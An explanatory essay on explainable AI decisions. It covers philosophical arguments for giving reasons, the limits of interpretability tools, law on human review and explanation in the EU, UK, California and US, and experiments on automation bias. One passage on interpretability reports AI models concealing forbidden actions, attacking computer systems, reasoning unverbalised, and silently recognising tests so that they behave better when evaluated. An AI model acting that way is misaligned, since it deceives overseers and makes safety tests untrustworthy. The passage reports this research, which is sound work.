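In 2019 a woman complained that the credit limit she was offered on Apple's credit card was one twentieth of her husband's. According to the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, Apple representatives reportedly told her they didn't know why but were not discriminating: "It's just the algorithm." A comparison of limits across all customers might have supported the claim that there was no discrimination, but she still would not have known why her own limit was so low or what she could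 do about it.

Several philosophers argue that people affected by a decision have a claim to reasons for it, however good the system's results are. According to Buijsman, Vredenburgh (2022) bases this claim on a right to informed self-advocacy. People need to know how a system of rules works to pursue their goals within it, and they need reasons afterwards to hold someone to account for mistakes or unfairness. A refused borrower, for example, might want to know whether to pay off a debt before applying again, and whether the lender confused her with someone else.

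Lazar (2024) argues that AI systems create and strengthen some people's power over others, and that such power has to be legitimate even if those who hold it use it for the common good. Explanations help the people subject to this power act as a counterweight to it, which protects their liberty, their equal standing and their ability to govern themselves collectively. Chan (2023) similarly argues that in medicine, respect for patients' dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment.

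Two insurers could refuse exactly the same claims and make the same number of mistakes, while one gives each customer its reasons and listens to the reply and the other sends only the result. If the first treats its customers better, accountability involves more than accurate results, and the first premise of the argument for relying on outcomes alone is false. Someone who cares only about results would have to say that reasons matter because they reduce mistakes in the long run, and that by assumption they have not done so here.

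The comparison is most persuasive when a decision seriously harms an identifiable person. Hardly anyone thinks a shop owes its customers an explanation of why its software ordered 40 boxes of screws rather than 50.

Much of what these philosophers ask for does not require seeing inside the model. For example, an organisation can publish what its system was trained to optimise and how well its human oversight and appeals work. But such information mostly helps people challenge the system as a whole.

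Counterfactual explanations can reveal more about one case by describing a change in the facts that would have changed the output. The insurer can find one by running the claim again with different details. It might learn that the system would have recommended payment if the customer had reported the theft within ten days instead of 30. But many other changes might have had the same effect, and the explanation doesn't show that the late report was a good reason to refuse. The insurer still has to check whether the policy sets a time limit. If the policy doesn't set one, the counterfactual has exposed a likely error.

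### Whether people meet the same standard

People also find it hard to explain their own decisions. An assessor may refuse a claim on a vague suspicion and then find a policy term to justify it. If organisations accept such decisions from people, it may seem unfair to reject a more accurate machine for being opaque.

Buijsman replies that even imperfect human explanations give others something to judge. If an assessor writes that the lock was inadequate, a colleague can look at the photograph of the lock and disagree without knowing what the assessor was actually thinking. People probably would not put so much mental effort into giving and following explanations if doing so did not improve important decisions.

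This seems a good answer, but it also lowers the standard for machines. The written reason is valuable because others can test it against the file and the policy, not because it faithfully records a thought process. If a reviewer can supply a reason that passes this test, the customer loses little by not knowing how the network works. However, the reviewer may have been able to find an equally respectable reason for whatever the network recommended. An insurer can check for this by giving some files to a second reviewer without the recommendation and seeing whether that person reaches the same decision for a similar reason.

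### What explanation methods can deliver now

Some software automatically explains black-box outputs, often by scoring how much each feature of a case influenced them. The insurer's screen might show "late report: 60 percent, missing receipt: 25 percent". Such scores are easy to read but hard to verify.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem with a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to track the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a great many tiny regions without correcting for those that would seem to respond by chance. Several popular methods for explaining neural networks can similarly produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights,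 which have not learned anything.

The paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and test it against alternatives. The insurer can ask its vendor for a simple version of this test. The vendor would run the explanation tool on the real network and on a copy with scrambled weights, then show assessors both sets of results without saying which was which. If the assessors found both equally convincing, their confidence in the tool's explanations would be very weak evidence that those explanations are accurate.

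Other evidence suggests that these methods often fail to produce understanding. Buijsman cites studies in which people who saw feature scores or counterfactuals were no better at predicting what the system would do next. Buijsman infers that current methods have not made the systems less opaque, so the studies are weak evidence about what a real explanation would achieve. Until such an explanation exists, though, an organisation can't count on its benefits. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel add that a misleading explanation can be worse than none, because it may lead people to trust an output without verifying it.

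Many newer systems are built on language models, which can write out their reasoning. This written reasoning can be useful evidence, but it may omit what mattered. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team was increasingly worried about reasoning that its models do not put into words. The company had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI had reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The insurer may therefore receive a clear explanation for the recommendation "refuse" without learning the system's actual reasons.

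Interpretability research is currently most useful to specialists investigating a model's behaviour. Since changing its priorities, Anthropic's team has spent more time finding out why models misbehave and catching them while they do so. Recent misbehaviour has included attacks on real computer systems and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. Anthropic now monitors its deployed models using tools that translate their internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

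These tools can find things that an outcome check would miss. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to audit Claude Opus 4.6, they found signs that the model had recognised some situations as tests without saying so, and other methods supported the finding. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, which would make the test results too optimistic.

The same tool can reveal that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation from context. If the insurer's system were built on a language model, specialists might discover that it had inferred a claimant's gender even though the form had no question about it. They would still need to find out whether this affected the recommendation. The insurer could test that more directly by changing the relevant words in a few hundred claims and running them again.

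Cammarata is more hopeful about the whole field. In InceptionV1, an image model that researchers have studied closely, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were. If language models are similar, tracing a single recommendation may become much easier. But labels for neurons still fall far short of an explanation that a refused customer could understand and dispute.

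### Models that people can read from the start

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, organisations should use models that people can read from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. Such a model can be a short list of rules or a points table. For example, a table for claims might add two points for a late report and three for a missing receipt, and any claim with five or more points would go to an investigator.

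The usual way to explain a black box is to build a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that the imitation can't be right about every case, because an organisation that had a perfect one could use it and discard the original. If the simpler model agrees with the insurer's network on 90 percent of claims, it wrongly predicts the network's output on the other 10 percent, which is 1,000 claims a month. Even where the two agree, they may have reached the same output in different ways.

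Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, particularly for data in meaningful columns such as dates, ages and amounts. Later evidence gives Rudin's view some support. Buijsman cites four studies published between 2020 and 2022, including one on public policy and one on fraud detection, that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. However, a readable model will not necessarily match a network at every task. For example, a points table has no obvious way to use a photograph of a burnt kitchen or a customer's description of the fire.

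The insurer can measure how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model by testing one on the same blind claims as the network. If the points table is 95 percent accurate, it makes 500 errors a month, compared with the network's 400. Reviewers who catch a quarter of the network's errors leave 300 uncorrected. With the points table, they would have to catch 40 percent to leave the same number, assuming they wrongly changed as many correct recommendations with either model. They might manage this because they could see which rule had produced a refusal and whether it fitted the case, but the insurer would have to measure whether they did. If the final decisions were equally accurate with both models, the points table would be the better choice because the insurer could also tell customers how it worked.

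### Explaining the decision

Buijsman concludes that a decision must be explainable but that the model used to reach it need not be. If an organisation couldn't use AI in any important decision until somebody had explained the model, it would have to give up systems that could help people. Buijsman proposes using AI in ways where its output is not the decision itself. It might suggest which medical tests to run, for example, and leave the diagnosis to a doctor. The doctor can then explain the diagnosis by pointing to the test results, without mentioning the AI.

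This answers most of the objections about contesting decisions and what organisations owe people. A customer who receives a reason from an assessor can dispute it with that assessor, and an ombudsman can judge it against the policy. The insurer also gets fairly definite guidance. Its system currently produces the word "refuse", which just restates the decision, and Buijsman's argument counts against that arrangement in particular.

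However, if a system is more accurate because it uses patterns that no person can see, a doctor who relies only on familiar reasons under this proposal will sometimes overrule the system when it is right. London's concern about patients applies here, as does Buijsman's concession about better results. A hospital with good evidence of such errors has to weigh them against the value of a reason that the patient can discuss.

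The AI's supporting role may also need explaining. If a network decides which claims an investigator examines, the investigator can give reasons for each refusal but can't explain why the network chose those customers. Someone whose honest claims are always investigated suffers delay and suspicion, even if the insurer always pays. The insurer should therefore compare how often it investigates different groups, and it could also investigate some randomly chosen claims to see whether the network's choices are better than chance.

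Most experts on one panel would be reluctant to let human oversight replace explanations. *AI Explainability*, published in 2025 by MIT Sloan Management Review with the consulting firm BCG, asked 30 experts from universities, companies and other organisations to respond to the statement "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems", and 77 percent disagreed or strongly disagreed.

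Their reasons differed. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank said that people who can't see how a system reaches its conclusions are reduced to a rubber stamp. If he is right, people can't effectively oversee an opaque system. Renato Leite Monteiro of the technology group e& argued that explanations also serve autonomy, fairness and due process, which would be a reason to provide them even if oversight worked perfectly. Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW said that developers need explanations to find faults and regulators need them to check compliance.

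An insurer that followed Buijsman's proposal could address much of Monteiro's concern by giving customers reasons they could challenge. The proposal would help Hoffmann's developers less, because they need to know about the model. The panel's 77 percent therefore does not settle whether anyone has to understand the network. The figure also only summarises expert opinion, as the panel did not test whether reviewers with explanations make fewer mistakes.

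A few panellists were more doubtful about explainability. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called it "a fallacy", because AI systems had become about as complex as the human brain. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute agreed with the majority that oversight doesn't remove the need for explanations, but said that when explanations are impossible, as they sometimes are, strong oversight and expertise in the field become critical. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank wanted organisations to specify what they need to explain, to whom and why. The article warns against "explainability theater" and against stressing explanations so much that people feel more in control than they are.

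### Four questions that accountability asks

Hardoon's advice suggests dividing accountability into several questions. Someone who holds an organisation to account for an AI system may want to know whether a particular output was right, whether the results are good overall, why a person received a particular result, and how the organisation will prevent a mistake from recurring. The table shows how far an outcome check answers each question in three cases.

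| Question | Mathematical proof | Drug dose | Refused insurance claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this right? | Yes, once a person has confirmed the formal statement | Partly | Yes, if the file is complete and the policy is clear |
| Are results good overall? | Yes | Yes, with a fair comparison between groups of patients | Yes, with a large enough random sample |
| Why this person? | Does not arise | No | No |
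| How is a repeat prevented? | The proof checker rejects every invalid proof | Partly | Partly |

A mathematical proof that can be checked is the best case for relying on checked outcomes without an explanation. A mathematician may still want to understand why the theorem is true, but nobody has lost money or liberty because of a proof they can't follow. Nor does anyone need to find out why the AI system sometimes writes invalid proofs, because the checker will reject them.

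A blood test can show whether a drug reached the intended level, but nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on a different dose, so comparing groups gives better evidence. If a hospital randomly gives 500 patients the system's dose and 500 the doctor's, and 60 in the first group have serious side effects compared with 90 in the second, the system's doses are probably safer on average. That gives a doctor a good reason to follow the system, but it doesn't explain why one patient's dose is lower than another's. Some patients will be content with the trial result, as they are with lithium. Others will want a reason about their own body, and Chan would say that respect for them requires one. If the side effects are concentrated among patients over 80, the hospital can stop using the system for that group at once and look for the cause afterwards.

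For the refused claim, a second assessor can establish whether the refusal was right, and the monthly sample shows how often refusals are wrong. But the customer gets a reason only if the assessor writes one down. If the refusal letter says that the policy lapsed on March 3 and the fire was on March 17, she can reply that she paid the premium on March 1 and enclose the receipt. If the insurer then finds payments missing from 30 other files, it learns that the fault may be in its payment records rather than in the network, which can help it prevent more wrong refusals.

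## What the law requires of human review and explanation

The law partly determines how much the insurer must explain and what its reviewers must do. Some laws require real human involvement in important decisions, and others give the people affected a right to reasons for them. None of the rules below bans black-box systems outright, but some are hard to satisfy if nobody can determine why a system produced a given result.

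The table shows the law as of early December 2026. In EU law, a provider is roughly the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What the human must be able to do | Explanation owed | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Organisations that make significant decisions about people without real human involvement | Reconsider the decision if the person asks | Yes, on request | May 2018 |
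| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Oversee the system with enough skill, authority and support | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of most listed high-risk systems | No separate requirement | Yes, on request | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |
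| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Organisations that make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Reconsider the decision if the person asks | Yes, information about the decision | February 2026 |
| California's automated-decision rules | Businesses that make certain decisions without human involvement | Interpret the output, weigh other information and change the decision (the rules then no longer apply) | Yes, on request | January 2027 |
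| US Regulation B | Lenders | No requirement | Yes, the main reasons for a refusal | Already in force |

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats this as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected.

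Guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as medical records.

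Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot escape the ban on solely automated decisions just by having an employee sign each one. An employee who routinely applies the system's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they show what a regulator is likely to look for.

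In December 2023 the Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency (case C-634/21). SCHUFA had given a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have learned little from either company, because SCHUFA would deny making a decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

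Under this ruling, the insurer's vendor may be making automated decisions about the insurer's customers if it runs the network on its own computers and sends back the word "refuse", and the insurer's reviewers nearly always follow that answer.

The court did not say how often reviewers must agree with a score to count as drawing strongly on it, and a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that they do. The insurer's network is right about 96 percent of the time, so perfect reviewers would agree with it that often too. A regulator would learn more from what the reviewers did in the cases the network got wrong, and from whether they looked at anything besides its recommendation.

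### What the person can ask to know

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation has made an automated decision of the kind Article 22 covers, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's finances too weak. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand (case C-203/22). Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough.

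The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. The insurer can produce this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, by rerunning a claim with different details.

The insurer should be more careful with software that scores the influence of each feature, because the court asked for the principles the company actually applied, and these scores may not reflect them. A counterfactual is easier to defend because anyone with access to the system can repeat the test.

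Companies often object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that objects on this ground has to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The vendor of the insurer's system therefore cannot rule out an explanation just by calling the whole network confidential.

If a human reviewer has properly considered the claim, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the customer's right to an account of the system's logic becomes much less certain. This may matter little to the customer if the reviewer gives reasons. The GDPR does not clearly require the reviewer to do so, though insurance law or the contract might.

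### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

As of early December 2026, Article 22 of the GDPR remains as the EU originally adopted it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes much of the package, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change could make it easier for companies to justify fully automated decisions under a contract.

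The member states seemed unconvinced by the change to Article 22 at first. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to have dropped it. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October, but White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on the final law cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to do so in February. The insurer should plan for the present rule and check again when the talks end.

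### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. The others are for uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, judging people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance.

Article 14 tells providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, its online edition of the amended text, the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

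- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

A black-box system can meet these requirements. For example, a reviewer can know that a system performs badly on handwritten forms, and overrule it on those forms, without knowing how it reads them. But the provider has to test the system extensively to find such weaknesses, and then tell the deployer about them.

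The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 26 sets duties for deployers, such as an employer that uses a high-risk system to sort job applications. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A recruiter who understands the system but needs a director's permission to reject its ranking would probably lack the required authority. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the system.

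### Making automation bias a legal duty

The Act names automation bias, a concept from psychology, in a binding rule. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the difficulties this creates. The provider must make awareness of this bias possible, but much of what makes people follow a system too readily depends on the deployer. Even if the provider adds an on-screen warning, the deployer still decides how many cases each reviewer must finish in a day.

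Awareness of automation bias is also hard to enforce. A reviewer can pass a quiz on it and still approve wrong refusals. One wrong approval does not prove that the reviewer was biased, because the same person might have made the same mistake without the system. To detect the bias, someone has to compare decisions on similar cases with and without the system's recommendation.

Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should require awareness of the bias rather than regulate the risk itself. They propose that technical standards draw on current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers be responsible for the result. A company that follows an official standard under the Act is presumed to comply, so a good standard could define the vague word "aware" precisely enough for an inspector to check. However, the standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI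 Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others are still in development.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, proposed a more demanding standard in 2022. It would require a public agency to produce evidence that people can perform the intended oversight before the agency relies on it. If the insurer had to meet this standard, it might test its reviewers with 40 planted errors before launch. If they caught only ten, the insurer could not present their review as an effective safeguard, however much training they had received. The AI Act does not explicitly require deployers to test their staff this way, but running such a test gives a company much better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate does.

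### From when the AI Act's duties apply

Most of these duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III now begin on December 2, 2027, and those for systems in regulated products on August 2, 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26 and 86. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time.

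Many systems will remain exempt after those dates. If a provider first sold a type and model of high-risk system before the relevant date, the Act's duties will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank could therefore buy an unchanged credit-scoring product in 2029 and still be exempt because the vendor sold the first copy in 2027. Vendors and customers may disagree about whether retraining a network every quarter changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

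These dates also affect the Act's right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most systems listed in Annex III. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so a bank that refuses a loan after real human review would still have to say what the system contributed and why the bank refused.

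This explanation covers the decision more than the model, so nobody would have to trace the network's calculations. The bank might say that the system placed the applicant in its highest risk group, and that an employee then examined three years of accounts and refused the loan because existing repayments already took up half the applicant's income.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that this right may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. The new right applies only where EU law does not already provide the same thing. It should matter most to people whose cases are actually reviewed by a human, since the GDPR right is weakest for them.

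It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amended list of dates, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, does not postpone it, so it formally began to apply on August 2, 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and the exemption for existing systems seems to cover their deployers too. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so Article 86 does not yet cover any. That seems the better reading of the text, though an applicant could reasonably argue the opposite.

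Two other provisions already apply to ordinary systems. Under Article 4, every provider and deployer must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with its systems. Since the amendment, companies no longer have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The new Article 4a lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if they strictly need it to detect and correct certain harmful biases. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The insurer could use this permission to check whether wrong refusals affect one ethnic group more than others, but the Act does not require it to do so.

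### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. The new section, *Automated individual decision-making*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

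Unlike in the EU, a British company may now make most significant decisions entirely by machine, although strict limits remain for sensitive data. In return, it must give people information about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A company that admits its process is automated can therefore comply by running a good appeals process. One that relies on token human review may wrongly believe it doesn't owe people these safeguards and fail to offer them.

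The Act does not specify how much involvement is meaningful, but ministers can define it further in regulations. In its AI guidance under the older law, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, had already advised that real involvement means reviewers should take an active part, weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, and consider all the available input data as well as other relevant factors. They also need the authority and competence to go against its recommendation. These points fit the new wording well, but a company should follow the regulator's latest guidance on the new articles.

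### Human involvement in California

California's privacy regulator has written one of the clearest definitions. Its rules apply when a business uses technology to replace human decision-making, or substantially replace it, in certain significant decisions. To count as human involvement, a person must meet three conditions:

1. They know how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision.
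2. They review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to the decision.
3. They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A Californian landlord might use software that scores prospective tenants. If the employee reviewing the score looks at nothing else, the review fails the second condition, even if the employee understands the score and can overrule it. The landlord must then notify applicants before using the software, let them opt out unless an exception applies, and explain on request how the software processed their information. One exception to the opt-out covers businesses that let applicants appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

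Businesses that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The final list does not include insurance as a category of its own, so the rules would not cover an ordinary claim for a stolen bicycle.

### Reasons for refusing credit, and checks on bank models

American lenders have had to give rejected applicants reasons for much longer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

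The reasons a lender gives an applicant must be the ones that actually affected its decision. If the lender used a scoring system, it must name factors that the system scored and may not leave out a main reason. It does not have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" can therefore be a lawful reason even if the applicant does not know how many more months would have been enough.

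Regulation B makes some black-box systems very risky to use, even though it doesn't require human review. Its rules on explaining refusals make no exception for complex models. A lender that cannot find out which factors drove a refusal cannot know whether the reasons in its letter are true, so it has to either test any explanation tool before relying on it or use a readable model.

Banks also have to satisfy their supervisors that their models work. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on validating models, which many banks came to treat as the standard. It described three parts of validation: evaluating whether the model's design makes sense, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The guidance was not a statute and gave customers no right to an explanation.

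The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, independent people who can find a model's limits and have enough influence to get it changed. When a bank could not see how a vendor's product worked, the guidance suggested relying more on testing how outputs respond to changed inputs and on comparisons with other models. A bank should confirm which version of the guidance its supervisor now applies, particularly for newer kinds of AI.

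### A reviewer with a minute and a half

Suppose the invented insurer operates in the EU and its two reviewers sign off all 10,000 claims, spending about a minute and a half on each. Articles 14, 26 and 86 of the AI Act probably do not apply to its system, even after 2027, because handling claims for fires, thefts and burst pipes is not in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, noted in August that the Commission's guidance on classifying high-risk systems was still a draft, so the insurer should check the final version. If the insurer also used AI to price health insurance, that system would be on the list.

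The GDPR is the more immediate concern. An insurer that refuses to pay for a burnt kitchen denies a customer money they claim under a contract, and the loss would matter to most people. If no reviewer was really involved, the refusal is an automated decision and the insurer needs one of the exceptions in Article 22.

None of the laws sets a minimum time for a review. A competent reviewer could confirm in a minute and a half that a policy lapsed two weeks before a fire, if both dates were on the screen. That would not be enough time to read a long file about a disputed lock, look at the photographs and compare them with the policy. A review of that claim in the same time would not meet the EU guidelines, which require the reviewer to consider all the relevant data. It would fail California's second condition for the same reason, and a British regulator would have good grounds to doubt that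 the reviewer's involvement was meaningful.

The insurer's computer records could settle the matter. If they showed that reviewers had opened the customer's file for only 1,500 of the month's claims, the other 8,500 decisions would have been signed without real review. A policy manual giving reviewers full authority to disagree would not help much, because in those cases they had seen nothing to base a disagreement on.

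The insurer could instead accept that some of its decisions are automated and argue that they are necessary for the insurance contract. It would have to show why a less intrusive method would not work, and having only two reviewers may not persuade a regulator. Claims that include medical records would need separate treatment because the rules for sensitive data are stricter. The insurer would also have to explain the system's logic to customers who asked, and offer them human intervention. The person who reconsiders a refusal would need time to read the whole file, because another 90-second review with the same recommendation would fail for the same reason as the first.

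## Why reviewers approve wrong outputs

A reviewer with six minutes, the whole file and full authority to disagree may still approve a wrong refusal. The recommendation may influence how they read the file, or they may have too little to gain from checking it. They may also share the system's biases, or have lost the skill to notice its mistakes. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers made an AI system wrong far more often than most systems in use. Such experiments can show that a cause is real, but not how many of the insurer's 400 monthly errors reviewers would approve because of it.

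### Anchoring and misplaced trust

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer who reads "refuse" before opening the file may look for a reason to refuse and stop as soon as they find one.

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays), each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the scores came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms that the least experienced radiologists scored correctly from 80 to 20 percent. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82 to 46 percent, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

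In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a system that people have reason to trust breaks down. Their 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system. The researchers call the participants physicians, but 18 of them were final-year medical students. All had read that the system was 96 percent accurate, but the researchers had arranged for 90 percent of its recommendations to be right in the first ten recordings, then 60 percent, then 50 percent, and none in the last ten.

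The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first ten recordings to 58 percent in the last ten. The system's recommendations for the last ten were all wrong, and there were only two possible answers, so participants must have accepted about 42 percent of those recommendations. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

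Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation and could then change it. The accuracy of these first answers did not decline significantly, so the later recordings were probably no harder. Yet in the last ten recordings, this group's final answers were right only 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent in the group that saw the recommendation first. People who judged first must have changed many right answers to wrong ones. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the gap between the groups may be partly chance, but the result does not support the idea that judging first is enough to protect reviewers from wrong recommendations.

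Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96 percent figure led participants to doubt themselves rather than the system. Participants' confidence in their own first answers had clearly dropped by the third set of ten, but their trust in the system didn't clearly drop until the fourth. In the experiment, however, the system deteriorated much faster than most real ones would. The researchers also paired each sound in the last set with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the final scores.

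In real use, people can miss a failure for much longer. Hundreds of American hospitals used a system that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see these alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how the system performs across all patients. The insurer's reviewers have the same problem because they see claims one at a time.

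A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Still, it suggests that the insurer's reviewers might overlook a fraudulent claim because the system had recommended paying it.

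Telling people how accurate a system is does not reliably correct their trust. Buijsman cites a 2019 experiment in which people agreed with a system 81 percent of the time after reading that it was 95 percent accurate, and 75 percent after reading that it was 60 percent accurate. The wording may matter more than the number. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified samples of dark and light cells with AI advice. In the first phase, when the advice was wrong, people made mistakes on 13 percent of samples if they had read that the AI was "20% wrong", 20 percent if they had read the equivalent "80% correct", and 29 percent if they had no information.

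### Whether AI is the problem or any wrong advice

Training is an obvious remedy, and one trial tested people who had already received it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

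Physicians who saw unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases averaged 73.3 percent. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group would have averaged about 62 percent on the other three.

The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether AI training works. Untrained physicians might have done worse still. A more basic objection is that wrong information generally makes people's answers worse, and a textbook with three wrong pages would probably have lowered the scores too. To show that people defer to AI in particular, researchers have to give the same wrong advice and attribute it to another source.

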